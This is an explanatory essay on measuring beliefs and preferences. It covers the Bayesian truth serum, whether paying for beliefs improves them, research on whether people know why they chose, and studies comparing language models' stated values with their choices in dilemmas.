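Scoring rules work only when there is an outcome to check answers against. No outcome will reveal whether someone enjoyed a film, and a researcher usually can't find out whether a scientist has ever left out an inconvenient result. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method for such questions. Respondents give their own answer and predict what percentage of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted.

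A respondent who chooses answer k receives

log(xₖ / gₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ log(yⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ is this respondent's prediction of that share, and gⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The researcher chooses the positive number α, which sets how much predictions count.

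The method works because people can treat their own case as evidence about others. Suppose scientists think it equally likely that 20 per cent or 60 per cent of them have dropped an inconvenient result. By Bayes' theorem, a scientist who has done so should put the chance of the higher figure at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent, and expect 50 per cent of colleagues to say yes. One who hasn't should put it at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or a third, and expect 33 per cent to say yes. If everyone answers honestly, the first term of the formula gives these scores:

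| True share | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

The scientist who has dropped a result thinks the first row is three times as likely as the second. She expects 0.11 for admitting it and −0.19 for denying it. Her colleague who hasn't dropped one expects 0.05 for saying no and −0.28 for saying yes. Each therefore expects to do better by telling the truth, even though the researcher can't check either answer.

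The argument requires many respondents who start from the same assumptions about the population and expect each other to be honest. A scientist who expects most guilty colleagues to answer "no" can't assume that "yes" will be surprisingly common. Like any other payment scheme, the method can't correct people's sincere mistakes about their own conduct or motives.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec applied Prelec's method to their own field in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). About 2,000 American academic psychologists answered questions about ten practices. The researchers promised all of them a donation to charity, and told some that its size would depend on how truthful the method judged their answers to be. In that group 35 per cent admitted having reported an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it,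 compared with 27 per cent of the others. More of that group also admitted stopping data collection early after getting the desired result (23 per cent, compared with 16) and falsifying data (1.7 per cent, compared with 0.6). But the two groups admitted leaving out some of a study's experimental conditions at almost the same rate, about 27 per cent.

Few psychologists would falsely confess to misconduct, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth. It is less clear that the formula produced them. Respondents may have become more candid because the researchers said they could detect and reward truthfulness, whether or not they followed the mathematics. According to Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, seeing why honesty is best takes even more sophistication here than under an ordinary scoring rule. As in Pittsburgh, much of the effect may come from simply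 telling people that honesty pays.

### Whether paid beliefs are better than unpaid ones

Researchers who have reviewed the evidence disagree about how much payment helps. Danz and colleagues describe earlier studies as showing that paid methods work better than unpaid questions. Charness and colleagues conclude that simply asking people works about as well as the complicated methods. They may disagree partly because they use different standards. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, say laboratory studies suggest that beliefs reported for pay predict participants' own actions better than unpaid reports do, but are no closer to the objective truth.

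Their own experiment compared three methods among 470 online workers in the United States. One group received a flat 20 cents for each belief, and the other two were paid for accuracy under either the binarized rule or a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. On known probabilities, such as dice rolls, the three groups were equally accurate on average, although paying for accuracy improved the answers of less educated participants. On factual statements and on how many other people would know the answers, the flat-fee group answered exactly 50 per cent most often and the binarized group least often. People with no idea should answer 50 per cent, but those who haven't thought about the question can easily give the same answer, so the difference suggests that paying for accuracy induced some effort.

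Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) report in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* that both paid methods took more time and effort than unpaid questions, and that the binarized rule led to larger errors about known probabilities. Being good with numbers reduced errors under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure but not under the binarized rule, according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research centre that published the paper.

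Charness and colleagues suspect that simpler payments would work better. For example, a researcher could ask participants to guess how many of ten people will make a certain choice, and pay a fixed prize if the guess is exactly right, or within one. When they wrote, hardly anyone had compared such methods with unpaid questions.

Two large survey experiments tested simple payments, with different results. In *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019) asked about 3,700 Germans to estimate average earnings and public spending per school pupil. Some could earn about a third of a euro for an answer close to the truth. Payment made people spend longer on both topics, but only their estimates of school spending became more accurate.

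The likely reason is that paid respondents looked up the answers online. Official figures for school spending were easy to find, while the researchers had calculated the earnings figures themselves. Paid respondents also gave the numbers at the top of the search results more often. In a further experiment with more than 4,000 people, the researchers offered no reward but encouraged some respondents to search, and this had almost the same effect on estimates of school spending as payment.

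Payment therefore made the answers more accurate but not a better measure of what people had believed. A researcher who wants to know why voters support higher spending needs the mistaken figure they had in mind, and would be misled by a correct one they looked up for the survey. Grewenig and colleagues also told one group that correct answers were important to the research, but this changed neither their answers nor how long they took. The effect of payment is therefore less likely to have come from a wish to please the researchers.

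In the other experiment, payment had a large effect, with little sign of searching. Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (*Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, 2024) asked 1,000 Americans to forecast inflation over the next year. Half received no reward for accuracy. The other half could earn $10 for a perfect forecast, and the bonus halved with each percentage point of error, though for some of them the forecast had only an even chance of counting. The average forecast was 6.1 per cent without the reward and 2.7 per cent with it, while professional forecasters expected 2.1 per cent. People also disagreed less when rewarded, as the standard deviation of their forecasts fell from 23.8 to 17.0.

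Paid respondents appear to have made more effort. They rounded less and took longer, and those whose payment was certain to depend on this forecast relied less on what they thought inflation had been over the past year. Paid and unpaid forecasts still differed after the researchers limited the influence of the highest and lowest quarters of the forecasts, so the change was not confined to wild guesses. In a second survey, paid forecasts also matched people's spending plans more closely, which suggests they were nearer to the beliefs people act on, although the plans were self-reported too.

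The payment formula may explain part of the drop. Suppose someone thinks inflation has a three-in-four chance of being 2 per cent and a one-in-four chance of being 10. Her average expectation is 4 per cent, but her expected bonus is about $1.90 if she reports 4 and about $7.50 if she reports 2. She might sincerely say 4 when unpaid and 2 when paid, without having thought any harder or changed her beliefs. Drobot and colleagues chose the formula because it was easy to explain, and acknowledge that it is not strictly incentive-compatible.

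They also say that payment closed the gap between men's and women's forecasts, but the evidence for this is weaker. Women's forecasts were 7.0 points higher than men's in the group paid only a flat fee, and 2.8 points higher in the group certain to earn the bonus for this forecast. The 2.8-point gap could be due to chance, but so could the drop from 7.0 to 2.8, because both gaps have wide margins of error. The partisan results from September 2024 in the previous section appear to come from the same survey, so they don't provide independent evidence that payment works.

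### Effort and candour

In *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy summarises Camerer and Hogarth's 1999 review as showing that payment makes people try harder and give fewer answers meant to make themselves look good. These two benefits arise in different circumstances.

Payment can help when respondents could give a better answer by thinking longer, as many seem to have done with inflation. It doesn't help people who lack the knowledge and can't find it, like the Germans who spent longer on the question about average earnings but were no more accurate. Longer response times alone are therefore poor evidence that a payment has made answers more accurate.

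Payment makes answers more candid only if respondents are holding something back, as some partisans do, and the reward outweighs their reason for doing so. Under the binarized rule with an $8 prize, exaggerating by ten points costs 8 cents on average, so someone who gets 10 cents' worth of pleasure from it will still exaggerate. Exaggerating by twenty points costs 32 cents, so many people might exaggerate by less than that.

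A student repeating a probability she has just read needs little effort and has no reason to lie. Payment therefore had almost nothing to improve, and its details could mainly confuse her. Known probabilities make errors easy to detect, but tests that use them are a poor guide to how well payment works on questions where people are lazy or biased.

### When payment changes the choice

Paying people to report their confidence in a choice accurately can distort the choice. Suppose a multiple-choice question pays $1 for the right answer, and a student thinks that A and B are equally likely to be right and that C is certainly wrong. The researcher also pays her up to M dollars, under the quadratic rule, for stating how confident she is in her choice. If she chooses A and reports 50% confidence, she can expect 50 cents for the answer and 0.75M dollars for her stated confidence. If she chooses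 C and reports zero confidence, she gets the full M dollars for her stated confidence and nothing for the answer. She therefore does better with C whenever M is more than 2.

A price list avoids this. If her confidence in her answer is c and she reports it honestly, her overall chance of winning the prize for the confidence question is

(1 + c²)/2

Her chance of winning the prize is 62.5 per cent if she chooses A and 50 per cent if she chooses C, so the prize now gives her another reason to choose the answer she thinks most likely to be right. The quadratic rule pays the same whether she is certain she is right or certain she is wrong, while the price list pays more only when she is certain she is right.

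Pęski and Stewart worked out which questions researchers can reward people for answering accurately in this way. Asking people what payoff they expect from their choice always works, but asking how likely they are to have reached the pass mark on a test does not, because the answers with the highest expected score may not give the best chance of passing. Suppose two questions depend on the same claim, which a student thinks is 60 per cent likely to be true. If she answers both as though it were true, she expects 1.2 correct answers but has a 40 per cent chance of getting none. If she answers one as though it were true and the other as though it were false, she is sure to get exactly one, which is enough if the pass mark is one.

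The original tournament study had a similar flaw. Participants earned a bonus for correctly guessing their rank in a group of four. Someone who expected to lose the tournament could have tried to earn the bonus by adding numbers badly on purpose and guessing that she would come last. Pęski and Stewart show that this incentive existed, but they don't show that anyone acted on it.

People who are paid for reporting a belief can also use the report as insurance. A player who cooperates in a game, for example, might predict that her partner will betray her, so that she earns something whatever happens. Charness and colleagues discuss a common remedy, paying for only the choice or the belief, selected at random. This removes the reason to insure, but the student still has a reason to choose C because her choice determines which belief the researcher may pay for.

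Asking people for their beliefs may itself change how they behave. In games where players contribute to a common fund, Rachel Croson found that people gave less after making paid predictions of what others would give. Simon Gächter and Elke Renner found that they gave more, and a third study found no difference. Researchers can ask for beliefs after the choice, but people may then adjust their stated beliefs to fit what they have done. Charness and colleagues recommend asking first for the belief or the choice, whichever matters more to the study.

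## Whether people know why they chose

Paying for accuracy helps only when respondents know the answer or can work it out. People can usually say why they bought a car or enjoyed a film without difficulty, but that doesn't show that they know. Someone who explains a choice may be remembering how she made it, or she may be working out, much as a friend would, what usually leads people to choose that way. An answer she works out like this can still be sincere, and it may even be right.

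An accurate answer therefore doesn't prove that people have introspective access to their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who learns he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror, which few would call introspection. To prove access, researchers have to show that people know more about their own reasons than an outsider could infer from the same evidence.

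### The stockings and the word pairs

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. A man who is asked why he enjoyed a party might say he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that he gets this answer by considering why people generally enjoy parties and checking that his worst enemies weren't at this one.

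Their best-known evidence came by accident, from a study of whether the smell of clothes affected shoppers. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected it, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance that suggested they found the question bizarre.

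Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers hold off on the first items they see and favour later ones. If so, a shopper might examine each pair in turn, find the last one smoothest, and say she chose it because it was smooth. She would be right about her reason but unaware of what had made that pair feel smoother.

*Telling Just What We Know* (December 2025), a re-examination of the stocking study, makes a related objection. It argues that introspection concerns the process of deciding, and that researchers have wrongly tested whether people know what caused that process. It adds that researchers have confused introspection with other activities, such as reasoning about a decision or looking back on it.

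This objection defends introspection but makes it less useful. A manufacturer who wants to sell more stockings needs to know what changes people's choices, and would waste money if she made the fabric smoother because shoppers had praised its smoothness. The objection also doesn't explain why shoppers denied that position had any effect when they could have said they didn't know.

Some of those denials may have been true, however. If 40 out of 100 shoppers choose the right-hand pair when 25 would do so by chance, position has changed at least 15 choices. The other 25 people might have chosen that pair wherever it lay. The group result shows that some people were wrong, but not which ones.

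The same difficulty affects a study in which 81 students memorised pairs of words. Nisbett and Wilson expected some of the pairs to influence the students' answers to later questions. For example, students who had learned "ocean" and "moon" might be more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the expected answers rose from 10 per cent without the pairs to 20 per cent with them. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, although nearly all could remember them. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Since the expected answers were half as common without the pairs, those explanations could have been correct for about half of the students who gave such answers.

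When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. But these reports bore little relation to the actual effects. For some words, nobody reported an influence, and for one, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the pair had probably influenced.

People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. But their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched without the noise. Others watched the film out of focus, and most correctly said this had not affected their ratings.

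Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that shoppers may have known position affected them but denied it to avoid looking silly. They also acknowledged picking situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the results can't show how often people misjudge their reasons in everyday life. But their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

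### Comparing people with outside observers

If people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause them, an outsider who asks the same question should give the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long application for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who had not seen the application predicted the effects of such details.

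The table shows how closely the readers' average reports matched the details' real effects and the observers' average predictions. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
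| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were accurate about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Most people can say, without examining their own thoughts, that good academic results ought to count as a sign of intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a very accurate report is no evidence of introspection if observers can match it.

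That standard is sensible, but this experiment was a poor test of it. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, so one unusual detail could change it a lot. If we treat the five details as a sample of all the details that might have mattered, a correlation of 0.11 is consistent with a true value between about −0.86 and 0.90.

Averages can also hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader reports her own reaction correctly. The average effect and the average report are both zero. An observer who predicts no effect will match the average and so seem to know as much as the readers, although she can't say how any of them reacted. Critics who re-analysed the data in 1978 found evidence that the readers had some access to their reasons.

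A later experiment suggests that how well people can explain a judgement depends on what they were doing when they formed it. Beauvois and Cambon (1997) found that participants accurately reported what had affected their judgements when they had been memorising the information, but not when they had been forming an impression of a person. The memorising participants seem to have based their judgements on the same theories about causes that they later used to explain them, so their accurate reports probably did not come from introspection.

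The argument then stalled. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, write that nearly everyone in the field cited Nisbett and Wilson but hardly anyone improved on their experiments. One obstacle was that nobody could say what a genuinely introspective report should look like, so researchers had nothing to compare a suspect one with.

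### Explanations for choices that people never made

Some of the clearest cases of confabulation come from patients whose brains can't supply the true reason. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the nerve fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. In a 1970s experiment, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed such a patient two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. He then chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel matched the snow, but when the researchers asked why he had chosen it, he said that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

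The half of his brain that answered had no information about the snow, yet he offered a reason instead of saying that he didn't know. The case therefore shows that a person can invent an explanation without noticing, but not how often this happens in people whose brain halves are connected. Confabulation is also much harder to catch in a healthy person, because the invented reason is usually plausible and nobody else knows the true one.

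Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. An experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs, and for three of these the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand over the rejected photograph.

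Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Even after the researchers described the trick and let people pick out photographs they thought had been switched, the total rose to no more than 26 per cent. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Of those who missed every swap, 84 per cent thought they would have noticed one.

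The participants explained these choices as readily as the ones they had really made. Independent raters found no difference in how emotional, detailed or certain the two kinds of explanation were. Some explanations could not have been the real reason, as when a participant who had picked a blonde cited the woman's dark hair. Others still reflected the original choice. For instance, one participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen her for her smile.

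In a further experiment in the 2006 paper, 80 people noticed 27.5 per cent of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues compared the wording of 228 explanations of real choices with that of 163 explanations of swapped ones, and found very few differences. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jams and teas. Shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then tasted or smelled their choice again and explained it. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

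However, people who miss a swap don't necessarily misreport their reasons. A participant who doesn't remember which face she chose may look at the photograph in her hand, find that she likes the eyes, and say so. That may be true of what she likes now. She is mistaken in assuming that it explains her earlier choice, and she assumes this because an experimenter she trusts has misled her about which photograph she chose. Many of the explanations, such as a nice face, could apply to either woman. Only explanations that depend on a feature that only the swapped-in face has are certainly false about the original choice.

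The similarity between the explanations doesn't show that people also invent reasons for their real choices. People may explain both real and swapped choices by looking at the photograph they are holding and describing what they like about it. If it is the one they chose, this could well lead them to the true reason. Johansson and colleagues say that their experiment can't identify the mechanism, and believe most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them. But inattention is probably not the whole explanation. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) cites evidence that many people still miss swaps when researchers take account of attention, engagement and social pressure.

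Choice blindness does show that confidence and detail are poor signs of a true explanation. An interviewer who heard only the answers would have had little chance of telling which choices people had really made.

### Comparing reported reasons with choices

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks argued that researchers had given unconscious influences too large a role in explaining decisions. The best evidence that people know their reasons comes from five later studies that Morris, Carlson and colleagues report in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Of the 1,144 Americans who took part, 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers.

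In two of the studies, people chose between imaginary homes to rent. In another, they chose between real films and at the end had to watch the trailer for one they had picked. Each person made 100 choices between two options, using a table that listed nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They knew to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

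The researchers then worked out from the choices how much each attribute had really counted. In the standard model, people multiply each attribute's value, x, by a weight, w, and add up the results:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.6, kitchen quality 0.3 and traffic −0.5. Home A scores 0.8 for size, 0.2 for its kitchen and 0.6 for traffic, so it is worth 0.48 + 0.06 − 0.30, or 0.24. Home B scores 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, so it is worth 0.41 and she chooses it. Someone who cared only about size would choose A. Many sets of weights would lead her to choose B, but far fewer would fit 100 of her choices. Researchers can use a computer to search for the set that fits best, then compare it with what she reported.

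For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. These are the averages:

| Study | Average correlation | Average without people who used one attribute | Observers' average correlation | People who identified their method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 35 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested | 36 |
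| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 47 |

A correlation measures only whether the two sets of weights rise and fall together, so it can be high even if someone exaggerates every weight. The researchers therefore also measured the gap between the sets. On a scale from −1 to 1, the reported weights were off by an average of 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films.

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which made their task easier because they only had to name it. But leaving these people out lowered the correlations only slightly. People also did more than identify attributes they had ignored. When the researchers looked only at each person's three most important attributes, the average correlations were still 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, though only 0.42 for films.

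People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Morris and colleagues described three short cuts: deciding on one attribute alone, giving equal weight to every attribute that mattered, and considering only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. People could use some or none of these, which made six possible methods. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly identified their own, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. People therefore knew something about their method, but most got at least part of it wrong.

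Sixty per cent of people used at least one of the short cuts. Much of the research from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighed all the attributes fully, so it may have counted some accurate reports as mistakes.

### What the chooser knows that an observer doesn't

Morris and colleagues also gave observers a better chance than Nisbett and Bellows had. Each observer saw all 100 of one person's choices and earned a bonus for correctly describing how that person had made them. The choosers were not paid for accuracy but still did better than the observers. Their reported weights explained about twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did for homes, and about five times as much for films. The choosers were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to identify the right method.

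This meets the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set in 1977, and it compares each chooser with an observer of the same choices, so averaging doesn't obscure what individuals know. But the observers' correlation for homes was 0.63, so people could have achieved much of their accuracy just by thinking about what they had chosen.

The remaining advantage might also have come from what people already knew about themselves, rather than from introspection. A woman who has always hated small homes could use that knowledge to work out why she rejected one, while a stranger couldn't. If this were the main explanation, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, and observers should have done better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. Morris and colleagues found neither pattern. They think introspection is the more plausible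 explanation, but agree that their data can't settle the matter. A stronger test would be to influence people's choices in a way they couldn't have predicted and see whether they could report the change.

Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who underestimated how accurate people would be. On average they predicted a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. But they were almost exactly right about the methods, predicting that 36 per cent of people would identify their own.

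Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including people's answers to questionnaires about their self-insight. A researcher therefore can't find the people whose explanations are trustworthy by asking how well they know themselves.

The task probably made reasons unusually easy to report. Few real choices come with a table of attributes, and the participants knew to watch how they were choosing. They also had no reason to hide a preference for a large kitchen, whereas an employer may not want to admit, even to himself, that an applicant's accent mattered. The fitted weights are also estimates, and the model assumes that people chose in the same way throughout. Morris and colleagues argue that errors in the model would mostly have made people seem less accurate than they were.

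The study also does not contradict the stocking result. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the homes and attributes so that position would not distort their estimates, but they asked people only about the nine attributes. Someone who tended to choose the home on the right could have reported perfectly how much weight they gave each attribute without being aware of that tendency. Researchers have since used the same comparison of fitted and reported weights to test language models, as a later section describes.

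### Written instructions and past choices

People who delegate a decision have to describe what they want well enough for someone else to act on it. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can do this. Between February and April 2026, they asked 267 Americans to make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The agent's choices could determine the participants' bonuses, so participants had a reason to write clearly and honestly.

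The participants then made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang used Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to predict these choices from different kinds of information:

| Information given to the AI agent | New choices predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None about the participant | 65 |
| The participant's written instructions | 71 |
| The participant's 13 earlier choices | 74 |
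| A description that AI wrote from those choices | 73 |

The difference between 71 and 74 per cent is less than half a choice out of 13, though it is too consistent to be due to chance. It looks larger beside the 65 per cent that the agent achieved with no information about the participant, because the instructions added six points to that and the earlier choices added nine. Two earlier choices could be as useful as the instructions if they came from the more revealing questions. Repeating the analysis with another model, GPT-5.4, gave similar results.

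People may have known what they wanted but failed to put it into words. AI-written descriptions did almost as well as the choices, so words could convey most of the information. Those descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' instructions. Participants could see their earlier choices while they wrote, and the gap between instructions and choices was smaller for people who said they were patient or comfortable with AI. Lack of effort or practice may therefore explain some of the gap.

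Some preferences are also harder to describe. Most theories of rational choice hold that someone who prefers a guaranteed prize to a risky larger one should still prefer the smaller prize when the chances of winning each are cut by the same proportion, but many people switch to the larger one. People who showed more such patterns gave less useful instructions. Their choices were also harder to predict from their earlier ones, but the difference was smaller. Someone who is drawn to certainty in one case and to a large prize in another has to explain when each matters, while a record of her choices contains examples of both.

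Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. Earlier choices gave better predictions for 46 per cent of them, instructions for 28 per cent, and the two did equally well for the rest. When participants could choose which to send the agent, only 56 per cent of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not clearly better than chance.

### Which reasons people report well

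People are most accurate about considerations they deliberately weighed, especially if the question names each one and comes soon after the choice. All three conditions held for Morris and colleagues' participants. People find it harder to describe the rule they used to combine those considerations, and seem to find it even harder to write one that somebody else could follow. They are worst at reporting influences they wouldn't regard as reasons, such as the order in which they saw the options.

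This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson predicted, although they explained it differently. They expected people to be right when the true cause was easy to notice and seemed plausible, and few other plausible causes were available. Someone who has just been punched by a stranger, for example, can correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. They also expected accurate reports from people who had learned formal rules for making a decision, such as university admissions officers and car mechanics. In their view, such people were only repeating the rules. The comparison with observers suggests that people often know something more, at least about choices like those between homes.

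People may know what their judgement is even when they can't explain it. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans. The shopper who was wrong about why she preferred the right-hand stockings still knew that she preferred them. So evidence that people are wrong about why they chose something is not, by itself, evidence that they are wrong about what they prefer.

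If a commuter says he drives because he values flexibility, a researcher could have him choose between journeys that differ in cost, time and flexibility, and see whether flexibility affects his choices as much as he says. If it doesn't, she has good reason to doubt his explanation. Even if it does, he may still drive mainly out of habit, because habit has little influence on choices between unfamiliar journeys. To test for habit, she would need to change his routine, perhaps by giving him a free rail pass for a month, and see whether he goes back to the car when it expires.

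## Whether language models choose what they say they prefer

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. If a user asks the model whether it would rather write poems or sort lists, it usually answers, but its answer may only repeat what people tend to say. Researchers therefore compare models' statements with their choices. In this research, a preference means a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

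### How researchers ask

The simplest method is to ask the model directly about its values, for instance whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, or how strongly it agrees with a statement about itself. Researchers also ask models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse. From many such choices, they can score each outcome so that the difference between two scores predicts which outcome the model will pick. A more concrete method is to describe a dilemma, for example one that arises while the model is monitoring a clinical trial, and ask which of two actions it would take. In the most demanding method, the model chooses between two tasks and then has to do the one it chose.

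Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a model's answer to a dilemma is as hypothetical as a survey respondent's promise to donate to a rainforest. A model that reads that it is steering a car towards five pedestrians only produces a letter, and then the conversation ends. Researchers often call these answers revealed preferences, though, because the model has to decide a particular case instead of endorsing a principle. Hypothetical answers can still show whether a model applies its principles consistently.

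The objection is weaker when the test asks for advice or a diagnosis. People use models to produce such text, so the answer closely resembles the model's ordinary work, even if nobody acts on it.

### Principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions and several concrete versions of each. GPT-4.1, for example, said it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to spare five, but not into two.

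To measure such gaps, they asked each general question in ten wordings and counted how often the model favoured a principle. They then counted how often its concrete choices followed the same principle. If a model favours a principle in 90 per cent of its general answers but follows it in 50 per cent of its concrete choices, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral replies to 84 per cent of the general questions on average.

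A second measure gives more weight to shifts away from a preference the model states almost every time, so a drop from 90 to 50 per cent counts about one and a half times as much as a drop from 70 to 30. GPT-4.1 scored much higher than Gemini on this measure, and Gu and colleagues concluded that context changed GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply. This conclusion goes too far, because both measures are calculated from the same answers and neither measures what happens inside the model.

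In some of the question pairs, the two questions also test different preferences. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while in the concrete version the model plays Peter or Kate and picks a date. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, criticises this role-play and also objects to counting a forced choice of pronoun for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias. GPT-4.1 was still inconsistent between the two roles, picking the better-looking date as Peter and the richer one as Kate.

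*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) matched statements to cases more carefully. The researchers reworded items from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as rules for giving advice, such as "I recommend that a person should be future oriented." Each of the 155 statements was paired with 16 short requests for advice, each with one reply that fitted the statement and one that went against it. After human checks, 2,262 requests remained. The researchers asked 25 models how far they agreed with each statement, then collected 20 replies from each model to each request.

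All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. For some models, the more strongly they endorsed a statement, the less their advice matched it. Taubenfeld and colleagues treat this as a sign that the ratings predict little, and warn against reading it as a stable reverse relationship.

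The impulsiveness result is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison used only requests on which fewer than 70 per cent of human judges agreed, to exclude those with an obviously right answer. A model that usually recommends caution could still favour the impulsive option in slightly more than half of these close calls. This doesn't explain why the ratings predicted so poorly which models would give more impulsive advice, though that is hard to predict when all the ratings fall in the lower half of the scale.

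### When models can answer "it depends"

Taubenfeld and colleagues also instructed the models to recommend exactly one action, because most otherwise said both were reasonable. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much such restrictions matter. They used 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and creativity, that an earlier study had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked 24 models which value in each possible pair should take priority, using five wordings of the question. The models then chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers knew which values each action supported, so they could count every choice as a win for some values and a loss for others.

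This gave two rankings of the values for each model, one from its statements and one from its choices. The researchers compared them using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is 16 and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. A result of −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

When models had to pick a side at both stages, the correlations varied widely, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored about 0.2. Mahajan and colleagues then let models say that two values were equal or that it depended, and left these neutral answers out of the ranking. The models still had to choose in the dilemmas. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, and those of other models also rose markedly. By the formula, the typical distance between a value's two ranks fell from nearly six places to about three and a half for Llama.

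Llama's choices in the dilemmas were the same in both comparisons, and only the record of its stated values changed. Suppose a model consistently puts truthfulness above creativity but has no settled preference between privacy and justice. If it has to choose between privacy and justice, the wording may decide its answer, and the researcher will still record a preference. If the model's choices in the dilemmas don't match that answer, it looks inconsistent. Letting the model say "it depends" keeps the answer about privacy and justice out of the record while preserving its preference for truthfulness over creativity.

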